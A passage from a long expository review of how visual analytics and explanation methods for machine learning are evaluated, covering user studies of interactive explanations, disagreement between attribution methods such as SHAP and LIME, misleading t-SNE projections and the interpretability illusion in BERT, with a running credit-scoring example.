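With p = 0.1 and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. So the developers of a system that fails nine times out of ten would probably find a convincing example, and readers would have no way of knowing about the failures. Subramonyam and Hullman found that authors generally didn't say how they had chosen which insights to present. The two researchers cite LSTMVis as an exception, because Strobelt and colleagues wrote that they had explored many possible analyses before choosing their examples.

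One case is enough to prove that a visual analytics tool can expose a real fault. For example, a user of the What-If Tool noticed a flat plot and fixed a bug in a working model. A company needs different evidence to know whether its engineers would fix more bugs with the tool.

Conclusions about models have a similar limit. If an engineer removes some training data, retrains a network and checks whether its accuracy on the validation data changes, she tests a claim about only that network and those data. To conclude that all networks of the same type learn in a certain way, she has to test other networks too. Subramonyam and Hullman found only a couple of papers that checked whether their insights were robust, for example by testing them on other inputs or another network architecture.

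### The defence from design studies

Many visualization researchers would answer that these criticisms apply the wrong standard. They see their work as a design study, in which they analyse a real problem with the people who have it, build a system to help, validate the design and reflect on what they learned. Meyer and Dykes (2019), in *Criteria for Rigor in Visualization Design Study*, argue that building a system is a way of gaining knowledge, and that nobody should expect another team to reproduce the process.

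Meyer and Dykes's argument depends on the problem being "wicked", meaning that the problem and its solution change together. The credit analyst might begin by asking why the network refuses so many self-employed people. After seeing a first prototype, she might realize that she really needs to know which records are incomplete, so the developers build something else. A second team, with another analyst and other prototypes, would end up with a different system even if both teams did good work. An experiment with a fixed task would miss how the analyst discovered what the task was.

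Meyer and Dykes say that the resulting knowledge can be more or less general, and give an example from a project with energy analysts. The most specific result was a program for comparing how much energy household appliances use and scheduling when they run. A more general result was the idea behind the program, "data sculpting", which means working with the output of energy models through a graphical interface. The most general result was that explicit methods for encouraging creativity contribute to new and effective designs.

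They propose six criteria for judging such work in place of reproducibility. Researchers should be informed about existing designs and theory, and reflexive, meaning they examine their own influence on the project. They should gather abundant material, including many observations, points of view and alternative designs. Their reports should be transparent about the process and evidence, and their claims should be plausible and resonate with other researchers.

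*Are We Making Progress In Visualization Research?* (2022) says that design studies aim for results that others can transfer to new settings, but that a single study may add relatively little to the field's knowledge. It suggests that a useful classification of design techniques might require results from many hundreds of designs. The researchers Wu and colleagues interviewed agreed that many systems only have to solve a specific problem, but they wanted the field as a whole to accumulate knowledge and saw poor generalizability as one of its weaknesses.

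Subramonyam and Hullman accept much of this defence. They say that relying on a few case studies isn't necessarily a problem in exploratory research, and that it may be too early to expect VIS4ML results to replicate. They object to papers that work like design studies but make general claims, such as that visual analytics has achieved "great success" in interpreting neural networks. Meyer and Dykes also want researchers to limit their claims to what they have learned, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

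The developers could claim from one case study that an analyst at the bank used linked scatterplots to trace low scores to blank fields. The case study also gives other banks a reason to try the same approach. The developers would need the experiment to claim that linked scatterplots help people improve credit models.

The design-study defence is less convincing as a reason to leave out results. If the bank built the system to reduce mistaken refusals, the developers can count those refusals before and after the analyst's repair. They don't need a control group or any claim about other banks to do this. The comparison would show whether the repair worked, though it wouldn't prove that the system was necessary. Of the 52 papers, 33 contain no comparable evidence.

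### What papers should report

Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that VIS4ML papers report seven things:

1. every dataset used in examples and evaluations
2. limits on the size of the data or model, including memory
3. how long people need to learn the system, and how long the experts in a case study took
4. what confused users and where they failed
5. statistics for the model, the pipeline and its use in practice, before and after any change
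6. the settings of pre-processing steps, and how the authors chose them
7. how much time and effort the authors spent finding the insights they present

Most of these items take little work to report, because a paper's authors already have the information. The fifth takes more, but it's the only one that shows whether an insight led to a better model. The last would help readers judge whether an example was typical or the best of twenty. Subramonyam and Hullman call the list tentative because they haven't tested whether it would improve research.

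Papers on systems from 2025 and 2026 follow some of this advice. The SAInT paper names its dataset (the first item), but neither it nor the XALIGN paper includes before-and-after statistics (the fifth). The XALIGN and ELIA papers partly meet the fourth item by reporting where participants were unsure or needed help.

PatchLens comes closest to testing an average benefit because its developers compared it with another tool. But they measured what people learned about language models, so even a clear difference between the tools wouldn't have shown that PatchLens helps people improve a model.

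These four examples are too few to show whether practice has changed since 2022, and there seems to be no newer count for VIS4ML. Zhang's preliminary look at visual analytics papers published after 2021 suggests that the pattern is much the same. In a related field, *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) found user evaluations in 25 of 48 papers, with a median of 12 participants. In almost all of these evaluations, researchers watched people use a system, interviewed them and gave them a questionnaire.

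## Does interaction help people understand a model or decide better?

Visual analytics researchers rarely run controlled experiments, so most of the evidence on this question comes from researchers in human-computer interaction and machine learning. They measure several outcomes, and an interface can improve one without affecting the others. At the bank, the four main ones would be:

- Comprehension: whether a loan officer knows how the network behaves. Researchers can ask her to predict its output for a new application.
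- Trust: her attitude towards the network, which researchers usually measure with rating scales.
- Reliance: how often she follows the network's recommendation.
- Decision quality: how often her own decisions turn out to be right, or how much money they earn or lose.

Two people can rely on a model equally often and still differ in how well they decide. Suppose the network classifies 80 of 100 applicants correctly, and two officers each follow it 75 times. The first accepts 70 of its correct classifications and 5 of its 20 mistakes. This officer overrules the other 15 mistakes and so makes 70 + 15 = 85 correct decisions. The second accepts 60 correct classifications and 15 mistakes, overrules only 5 mistakes, and makes 60 + 5 = 65 correct decisions.

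Comprehension tests also have a limit. Pinto and Paquette point out that people can predict the output of a simple enough model by applying its parameters mechanically, without knowing what the model is for or what its features mean.

### Understanding an admissions algorithm

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues tested whether interaction helps people understand an algorithm for university admissions. They trained a linear model on 100 invented applicants with 15 attributes each, such as test scores and grades. The model sorts applicants into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept.

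The 199 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms, each used one of four interfaces or a control page that only listed the attributes. Two interfaces were interactive and let participants change an applicant's attributes to see the new decision, while the other two were static and let them browse fixed profiles. One interface of each kind was "white-box", with a bar chart of how the weighted attributes add up to the decision, and the other was "black-box", without the chart.

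Participants then answered 12 questions about the model, such as whether raising an applicant's verbal or quantitative test score would help more. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three attributes, because people would guess that better grades help even if they had learned nothing about the model. Adding each condition's estimated effect to the control group's average gives these results:

| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes |
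|---|---|---|
| Control page | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interaction added about two correct answers and 4.75 minutes. The differences in the table are slightly smaller, at 1.5 to 1.8 answers and just over four minutes, apparently because Cheng and colleagues grouped the control participants with those who used static interfaces. They also write that all four interfaces improved on the control page, but the gain for the static black-box version was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

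The advantage of interaction is still clear, but its cause is less clear. People who spend twice as long on a task may learn more from any interface. Cheng and colleagues also do not make clear whether participants could still use the interface during the quiz. If they could, some may have entered the profile from a question and read off the answer, which requires much less understanding than predicting it.

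How well people thought they understood the algorithm didn't always match their scores. The white-box chart improved scores by about one correct answer but didn't make participants feel they understood the algorithm better. Participants with more technical experience reported better understanding but didn't score higher. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have missed the chart's benefit and overestimated the more technical participants' understanding.

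None of the interfaces changed participants' trust. Some said they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, however it worked, and others wanted a chance to argue their case to a person. A better explanation of the model doesn't address either concern. The hidden attribute names also made some participants in every condition suspicious.

### Making predictions with an interactive explanation

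Cheng and colleagues didn't ask participants to make admissions decisions. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested whether interaction improves people's decisions. The study used three tasks, with 1,296 online participants for each. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five.

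A linear model helped with each task. The static explanation coloured the features or words that most influenced the model's prediction. The interactive version also let participants edit a defendant's profile or delete words from a biography, see how the prediction changed, and look up the model's weights. Participants first studied a few examples and then judged 20 cases. Liu and colleagues varied the help in each phase, creating six conditions of 216 people each, including one without help from the model.

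Half of the 20 cases resembled the model's training data and half did not. For the pretrial task, for example, the model had learned only from defendants aged 25 or older, and the unfamiliar cases were younger. Liu and colleagues expected people to notice more of the model's mistakes in these cases. Without any help, people's accuracy compared with the model's as follows:

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
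|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Repeat offence | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Interactive explanations didn't make people significantly more accurate than static ones did in any task, and they didn't stop people from following the model's wrong predictions. Help improved accuracy in the profession task, but in the two tasks about defendants, no form of help made a significant difference to accuracy compared with no help.

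On familiar cases, people with the model's help were less accurate than the model alone in all three tasks. The gap was mostly smaller on unfamiliar cases, partly because the model did worse on them, but people never significantly outperformed it.

Participants nevertheless found the interactive help more useful in both tasks about defendants. Those in the interactive conditions took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 in the others, and were more likely to name age as important in the pretrial task, and race and sex in the repeat-offence task. Liu and colleagues suggest that the controls may have reinforced existing biases, although this part of the study was exploratory and relied on what people said had influenced them.

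Participants in a 15-person pilot study tended either to ignore the controls or to play with them excessively. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used the controls to learn where the model's decisions changed, then saw no need for them during the predictions.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because the two teams asked different questions. A participant who understood the pretrial model perfectly could reproduce its predictions, which were right in 68.4% of familiar cases. To do better, she would need to know which predictions were wrong. She had the same seven features as the model and no experience of such cases, so understanding the model gave her little basis for correcting it.

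### Do explanations improve the team?

People may have a better chance of correcting a model when they are about as accurate as it is. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested this idea by having people classify book and beer reviews as positive or negative and answer questions from a US law school entrance test. According to Liu and colleagues, people working with the AI did better than the AI alone on these tasks. For beer reviews, people alone were right about 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time.

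The explanations don't seem to have produced this advantage. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the review tasks and estimated how much each of four kinds of explanation changed people's accuracy. The estimates ranged from no change to a gain of one percentage point for book reviews, and from no change to a loss of two points for beer reviews. The loss occurred when people saw reasons for both possible answers.

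Liu and colleagues also cite several studies, including Bansal's, in which explanations made people agree with the AI more often. Relying on the AI more can leave the quality of their decisions unchanged. If explanations lead a loan officer to accept eight more of the network's correct judgements and eight more of its mistakes, she follows the network 16 more times but makes the same number of correct decisions.

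Guo and colleagues found a more positive result in an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps of important words improved accuracy by 10 percentage points, and examples of similar reviews improved it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words improved it by 7, and the three confidence intervals overlap, so there is little evidence that the choice of words mattered. Liu and colleagues report that people are about 51% accurate on this task without help and the AI is about 87% accurate, so any display that makes people follow the AI more often could help them.

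According to Guo and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others also found that adding explanations didn't significantly improve decisions made with AI. That result is an average, and some designs do better. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples. In one study, people made better decisions about new uses for existing drugs when they saw explanations drawn as paths rather than other visualizations. In the other, people became better at deciding independently when the system contrasted its recommendation with the choice it predicted they would make.

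### Data scientists and their tools

Online participants usually see a model for a few minutes, while a data scientist may work with one for months. *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) studied how professional data scientists used an interactive system for exploring GAMs, the additive models that GAM Changer lets users edit. According to Microsoft, the system's main views are linked charts that show feature importance, each feature's overall contribution and the explanation of a single prediction.

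Gamut is a design probe, a working system that researchers give to people to learn how they think and what they need. Hohman and colleagues found that data scientists had different reasons for interpreting models and adapted their explanations to different audiences, which meant weighing simplicity against completeness. A probe can help developers decide what to build, but without a comparison it can't show whether Gamut's linked charts improve understanding or decisions.

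In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues examined how data scientists use two existing tools, a GAM package and the SHAP package. After six pilot interviews about common problems, they observed 11 data scientists using the tools and ran a survey. In a summary of the study, Jude (2020) reports that data scientists tended to trust the tools too much.

Trust in an explanation tool differs from trust in the model. A credit analyst could distrust the loan network and still accept whatever a SHAP chart shows. More faithful explanations wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, because an analyst can misread even the exact curves of a GAM.

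### Experiments with language models and conversation

Some researchers have tried to make explanations more conversational. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) compares text, dialogue and interactive explanations of a decision-making system. It analyses participants' answers for six facets of understanding, such as the ability to explain, apply knowledge and take another perspective. All six appeared during the study. The paper describes dialogue as a valid alternative and a good way to find out how people understand an explanation, but this kind of analysis can't show that people decide better after a dialogue.

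Nuthalapati and colleagues use a language model to help people check their conclusions. A user looks at a chart of SHAP values and types what she thinks it shows. The language model turns her statement into a precise claim, and the system highlights the relevant parts of the chart or adds a better one. For example, a user writes that a scatterplot from a diabetes model shows blood pressure contributing to the disease's progression in most patients. The system rephrases this as a comparison of the number of patients with positive and negative attributions. It then draws a chart that makes the numbers easier to compare, and the user can see that her claim is wrong.

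Twenty-five people tried the system online, and 84% called the added charts very helpful. When participants did not at first notice that a statement was wrong, they caught the error 56% of the time after seeing the added charts. Catching errors is closer to a test of comprehension than rating the charts is, but Nuthalapati and colleagues describe no control group, so some participants might have caught the error by looking at the original chart again. It would also help to know how often the added charts led people to reject a correct statement.

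These results do little to change the overall findings from 2019 and 2021. Like the studies of PatchLens and ELIA, these experiments add to the evidence on comprehension and usability, but they don't test whether people make better decisions with an interactive explanation than with a static one.

### An explanation's value as a gain in payoff

Hullman, Guo, and Ustun propose that researchers define a decision before they test an explanation. This means specifying the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each state, and a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a in state s. The explanation is valuable if it increases people's expected payoff.

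The best possible result with some information V is

R_V = E_v [ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

For each value v of the information, an ideal decision-maker chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. R_V is the average of these payoffs. With no information about the individual case, she has to choose the same action every time, so her best expected payoff is R_∅ = maxₐ E[u(a, s)].

Suppose the bank earns €1,000 on a loan that the applicant repays, loses €3,000 on one that defaults, and gets nothing if it refuses. Overall, 80% of applicants would repay. If the bank approves everyone, it earns 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = €200 per applicant. This is better than refusing everyone, so R_∅ = 200.

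Suppose a quarter of the applications contain a warning sign, such as an unusual combination of debts and income. Only 50% of these applicants would repay, compared with 90% of the others. Approving an applicant with the sign would lose €1,000 on average, and approving one without it would earn €600. An ideal officer who reads the applications approves only those without the sign and earns 0.75 × 600 = €450 per applicant, so R_X = 450.

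An explanation can't improve on this. The bank computes it from the application and the network's output, so for each application x and output ŷ there is only one possible explanation z. Therefore

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The ideal officer already has x and ŷ, so seeing z doesn't change her beliefs about repayment or her decision. If she has the whole application, even the network's score doesn't change them, because the network computed that score from the application.

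Real officers may miss the warning sign. Suppose an officer without an explanation overlooks it in 60% of the applications that contain it, and approves them. This costs 0.25 × 0.6 × 1,000 = €150 per applicant and leaves €300. If an explanation draws her attention to the sign, so that she overlooks it only 20% of the time, she earns €400. Guo and colleagues use three quantities to describe such a case:

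| Quantity | Calculation | Value per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value: the most that anyone could gain from information about individual cases | 450 − 200 | €250 |
| Human-complementary value: how much of this people's own decisions don't already capture | 450 − 300 | €150 |
| Behavioural value: how much people actually gain when they receive the explanation | 400 − 300 | €100 |

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation method because its calculation doesn't involve the explanation. If this value is close to zero, researchers should choose another task. Measuring the complementary value requires only a pilot study without explanations, but measuring the behavioural value requires an experiment in which only some people receive the explanation.

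Guo and colleagues describe several ways people fall short of the ideal. An officer may get only a vague impression of a long application, and an explanation can make the useful information easier to extract. She may also have the right beliefs but choose carelessly. The explanation could then help her judge whether the network is right, for example by letting her compare its reasons with her own. This comparison can also fail, as in the pilot study by Liu and colleagues, where participants rejected the model's predictions when its reasons seemed counterintuitive, such as a violent offence lowering the predicted risk.

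An officer who knows nothing about lending or the network's reliability can't make this comparison. A list of attributions wouldn't help her, but knowing that the network is right about 90% of similar applicants would.

These quantities fit the results fairly well in the reanalysis. For the review tasks, most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions contained. People were much worse at recognizing deceptive reviews, so they had more to gain. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the lack of improvement on the review tasks, but they knew the results when they did the analysis. Making such predictions before an experiment would be a stronger test.

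The proof that an ideal reasoner gains nothing also assumes that she knows exactly how likely repayment is for every possible application. The credit analyst doesn't know this, and often uses explanations to learn how applications relate to repayment.

The result can also fail when the question is about the model and the reasoner doesn't have the model. Guo and colleagues demonstrate their method on two small language models, only one of which had toxic comments in its training data. The task is to tell which model wrote a response, given the prompt, the response and some sparse autoencoder features. The two models could give the same response with different activations, so the features could help even an ideal reasoner. Someone who had the model could compute the activations and would again gain nothing from the features.

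In this demonstration, accuracy rose by four percentage points with five features but did not rise with one. However, another language model made all the "human" decisions, so the result is not yet evidence about people.

### Exploration without a fixed payoff

A visual analytics researcher could object that the benefit of exploration isn't fixed in advance. In the wicked problems Meyer and Dykes describe, people discover the question only as they work.

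Guo and colleagues show how to compare explanations when the question is known but the payoffs are not. When there are two possible states, each set of payoffs implies a threshold, the probability at which the best action changes. If the bank gains 1,000 from each repaid loan and loses 3,000 on each default, it should approve applicants whose chance of repayment is above 75%, because 0.75 × 1,000 = 0.25 × 3,000. A larger loss on each default would raise the threshold. Researchers can compare two explanations at every threshold, and if one is always at least as informative as the other, it is the better source of information whatever the payoffs are.

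They also suggest using the lowest theoretic value over all thresholds as a cautious estimate, but this can be too cautious to be useful. A bank with a threshold of 40% would approve both groups in the example, so information about individual applicants would be worth nothing to it. That makes the minimum zero, even though the same information is worth €250 per applicant to the first bank.

Interaction is harder to evaluate when analysts don't know their questions in advance, but the goal of their exploration may still be clear. For model debugging, Guo and colleagues define the action as the choice of a repaired model and the payoff as its accuracy on new data. The bank could therefore compare the accuracy of the models that analysts produce with and without an interactive system, even if nobody knows beforehand that the fault involves blank fields.

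This doesn't work for an analyst who wants to understand the network without changing it. Researchers could plant several faults and give her a point for each one she finds, but they would also have to deduct something for each false discovery. Suppose analysts report six real and six imaginary faults with one system, and four real and one imaginary with another. If the researchers deduct 0.2 points for each imaginary fault, the first system wins by 4.8 to 3.8. If they deduct a full point, the second wins by 3 to 0. They would have to choose the penalty before the experiment, and the right choice depends on how much time the bank would waste on a fault that doesn't exist.

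## When do explanations and their pictures mislead?

An analyst can report a fault that the network doesn't have for any of three reasons. The explanation method may misdescribe the network, the chart may misrepresent a correct explanation, or she may have looked at so many charts that one showed a pattern by chance. Subramonyam and Hullman found that VIS4ML systems commonly depend on post hoc explanation methods, which often lack any guarantee of faithfulness. Many systems then average, cluster or project the output of these methods, so one analyst may face all three problems at once.

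### Disagreement between explanation methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. To spot conflicts, the data scientists compared the most important features, the order and signs of those features, and the relative order of features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought the raw values from different methods weren't comparable.

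Explanation methods can conflict even when none of them is wrong. For example, the model f = 3a + 2b + c might have independent features with averages of 0, 2 and 7 in the data, and receive the input a = 1, b = 2 and c = 5. The gradient for each feature is its weight. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, while SHAP multiplies the weight by the input minus the average.

| Feature | Gradient | Gradient × input | SHAP |
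|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 5 | −2 |

Feature c is the least important by gradient and the most important by gradient × input, and it lowers the output according to SHAP. All three columns are correct. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Gradient × input divides up the output (3 + 4 + 5 = 12). SHAP divides up the difference between this output and the average output of 11 (3 + 0 − 2 = 1).

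Krishna and colleagues turned the data scientists' criteria into six measures. Let TF(E, k) be the k features with the largest attributions in explanation E, ignoring their signs. Feature agreement is the share of these features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |TF(E₁, k) ∩ TF(E₂, k)| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures apply to any chosen set of features. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, and rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For the example, with k = 2 and all three features in the last two measures, the results are:

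| Measure | Gradient and gradient × input | Gradient and SHAP | Gradient × input and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Feature agreement gives all three pairs the same score, although the first pair ranks the features in exactly opposite orders. The amount of disagreement a researcher reports therefore depends on the measure.

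Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explanation methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a tabular dataset with seven features about criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger for a network that sorts news sentences by topic, where rank agreement among the 11 most important words in a sentence was below 0.1 for most pairs.

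For images, agreement between methods varied widely. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored units may affect agreement, but the two comparisons also involve different methods.

On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The linear example suggests why. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of an input. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so SmoothGrad returns the weights, just as plain gradients do. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline (a reference input) to the actual input. If the baseline is zero,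 it returns each weight times its input, just as gradient × input does. Many networks are close to linear near a given input, so the same reasoning may apply to them.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if they use the same baseline, path, altered inputs and value function (v(S) in SHAP). It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. An analyst who skips these checks may spend time investigating a disagreement between two explanations that are both correct but answer different questions.

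### What practitioners did about conflicts

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues chose five pairs of conflicting explanations from the COMPAS network and showed them to 25 people. About half worked in industry and half in universities, and 12 had also taken part in the interviews. For each pair, participants said which explanation they would rely on, or answered that it depends.

Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient × input in 7.0%. They gave several reasons that don't involve checking what the network does. In 33% of cases they gave a general reason, such as a method's theory or a more recent publication date. In 32% they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

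Choosing an explanation by intuition carries the same risk here as in the fishing vessel case. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate bias in the data. Someone who rejected the explanation as implausible would have missed this possible problem.

Krishna and colleagues also report that, among respondents who said they encountered disagreements between explanations in their daily work, 86% used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve them, but this group had only 14 people. The study shows how people choose between two charts on a screen, and they might do better with access to the model.

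### Finding disagreement with GALE and Visagreement

Explanation methods that disagree about one applicant may agree about most others, so several tools compare methods across a whole dataset. *Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (Xenopoulos, Nonato and colleagues, 2022) introduced GALE, which summarizes each method's output as a graph.

For the bank, GALE would treat each applicant's five attributions as a point in five-dimensional space. An algorithm called Mapper divides the network's scores into overlapping ranges, such as 0 to 0.4, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 1. Within each range, it clusters applicants with similar attributions. It draws each cluster as a node and connects nodes that share applicants. A single chain would suggest that applicants with similar scores have similar explanations, while separate branches would suggest that the network reaches the same score for different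 reasons.

To compare two methods, GALE records the score at which each branch or loop in each method's graph begins and ends, then matches the branches and loops of one graph with those of the other. The distance between the methods is the largest mismatch in the best matching. If the only difference is that a branch begins at 0.20 in one graph and at 0.25 in the other, the distance is 0.05. Users can trace each branch back to the applicants in it and see where the methods differ.

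Xenopoulos and colleagues tested GALE on artificial data in which the correct label was 1 whenever any of five features was zero. They combined three explanation methods with five baselines, one of which was all zeros. That baseline treats zero as neutral, although zero is the only value that matters. Across 20 datasets, the three combinations that used the zero baseline differed clearly from the other 12.

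The researchers conclude that users should be cautious about attributions that differ greatly from the consensus. The consensus was right in this test, but it also depends on which methods they included. If 12 of the 15 combinations had used the zero baseline, the three better ones would have been the outliers.

GALE can also miss an obvious conflict between two methods because it doesn't track which feature each attribution belongs to. If one method swapped the attributions of income and debts for every applicant, the distances between the points would stay the same, so the two graphs would be identical. The distance between LIME and SHAP was 0.00 or 0.01 on all seven real datasets in the study. This shows that their attributions have a similar structure, but they may not highlight the same features.

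*MOUNTAINEER* (2024) presents an interactive system based on such graphs. Users select regions where two methods disagree and look up the feature values of the cases in them. *MOUNTAINEER* suggests that domain experts can then judge which method better matches reality. As with the fishing vessels, the experts could favour a plausible explanation over a faithful one.

*Visagreement* (Silva, Guardieiro and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations case by case for tabular data with two classes. Its main display, the "(dis)agreement space", helps users find the cases on which the explanation methods agree or disagree most. The credit analyst could select the applicants with the most disagreement and check whether they have anything in common, such as a blank field.

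Silva's *Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection* summarizes three case studies that used the tool on seven datasets. Agreement between methods didn't correlate with either of two measures of explanation quality, and no features consistently caused the disagreement. But the models performed significantly worse on the cases with the most disagreement. A follow-up on two education datasets also found a strong correlation between disagreement and model performance.

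Silva and colleagues present Visagreement as a way to decide when to trust an explanation, and four experts who evaluated it found it effective. The case studies better support using it to decide when to question a prediction. If the explanation methods conflict about an applicant, the loan officer may have reason to doubt the network's prediction, even if she can't tell which explanation is right.

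### Why agreement doesn't prove correctness

Methods can agree because they share a flaw. Suppose the bank uses two methods that both remove a feature by setting it to zero. Replacing the self-employed applicant's false zero with another zero changes nothing, so both methods would wrongly show that it has no effect on the score, as in the deletion test. More methods of this kind would only make the wrong answer look better supported.

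*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) cites Neely and others, who question whether agreement with LIME or Integrated Gradients makes attention-based explanations valid. That conclusion requires independent evidence that the LIME or Integrated Gradients explanation is itself correct.

Agreement between explanation methods also depends on how developers train the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes this agreement part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This could make a network easier to work with, but agreement wouldn't show that the explanations are complete or the decisions fair, since the methods could also agree about a network that discriminates against women.

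Researchers might use faithfulness measures to test how well an explanation reflects the model, but these measures can conflict with one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that having so many to choose from leaves users unsure how to proceed. Changing the input or the model gives more direct evidence, as long as the change matches the analyst's question.

### Averages and projections

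A chart can make explanation methods appear to agree on a false conclusion, even when each method is correct. In XALIGN, each heatmap cell shows the average signed attribution for a range of feature values, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues write that users judge agreement between these heatmaps by eye. For the earlier model f = 4·x₁·x₂, the positive and negative attributions of x₁ cancel out, so the cells for x₁ would show 0 for both SHAP and LIME. Both heatmaps would suggest to users that x₁ has no effect, although it can change the output from −4 to +4.

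Projections cause different problems. Van der Maaten and Hinton published t-SNE in 2008, and visual analytics systems often use it to plot activations or attributions. It first calculates how strongly each point i should attract each other point j:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j in the original data. The user chooses the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and t-SNE sets each point's σᵢ to match. The algorithm then arranges the points on a plane so that weights calculated from their new positions are as close as possible to the original weights.

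The size of a cluster on the screen is therefore a poor guide to how spread out it really is. If one group of applicants is ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE makes σᵢ ten times as large for its members. Since (10d)² / (10σ)² = d² / σ², the weights within the two groups are the same, and t-SNE tends to draw the groups about equally large.

Gaps between clusters can also mislead. With σᵢ = 1, the numerator is about 10⁻²² for a point 10 units away and about 10⁻⁸⁷ for one 20 units away. Both are practically zero, so the difference between them has almost no effect on whether t-SNE draws the second point farther away than the first.

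t-SNE can even show clusters in random data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson drew 500 random points from a single cloud with 100 dimensions. With a perplexity of 2, the plot showed distinct clusters. In a cloud like this, most points are about 14 units apart, and a point's nearest neighbour is perhaps 11.5 units away. Even with σᵢ = 2, that neighbour gets nearly 3,000 times as much weight as a point 14 units away. t-SNE therefore pulls each point towards a few others that are close only by chance.

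The same data can look quite different when plotted with another perplexity, so an analyst should try several values. A cluster that persists could still be an artifact of the formula, which is the same in every version of the plot, so she should also compare its members with other applicants on the original features.

GALE has a similar weakness. Xenopoulos and colleagues ran LIME 30 times on a diabetes dataset and summarized each set of explanations under two Mapper settings. The graphs averaged 4.3 separate pieces with tuned settings and 36.4 with fixed ones. The tuning procedure selects stable graphs with few pieces, so the lower number partly reflects the procedure rather than the data.

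### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Lists of examples can mislead in much the same way as charts. Researchers often look at the texts that activate a neuron most to find out what it responds to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this method on the language model BERT with texts from different datasets. A neuron's strongest examples could share a simple theme in one dataset, while the same neuron seemed to represent something else in another. They called this an "interpretability illusion".

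Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 1.0 on questions about money, 0.9 on battle scenes and 0.8 on recipes. Its ten strongest examples are all about money in a collection of questions from the web, but all battle scenes in a collection of novels. Researchers who look at only one collection would confidently give the neuron a clear label, because all ten examples fit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow part of English, and partly to BERT's internal representations, which place similar sentences close together. As a result, the strongest examples from one dataset are likely to resemble each other whatever the neuron represents. The same effect appeared for combinations of neurons. Researchers who label features in a sparse autoencoder from the strongest examples should therefore check those labels on several kinds of text.

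### False findings from many views

Even a faithful explanation in a well-designed chart can show a pattern that arose by chance. Suppose the credit analyst compares refusal rates across 20 characteristics that have no real relation to refusals, such as the day of the week on which people applied. If she tests each one at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is

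1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

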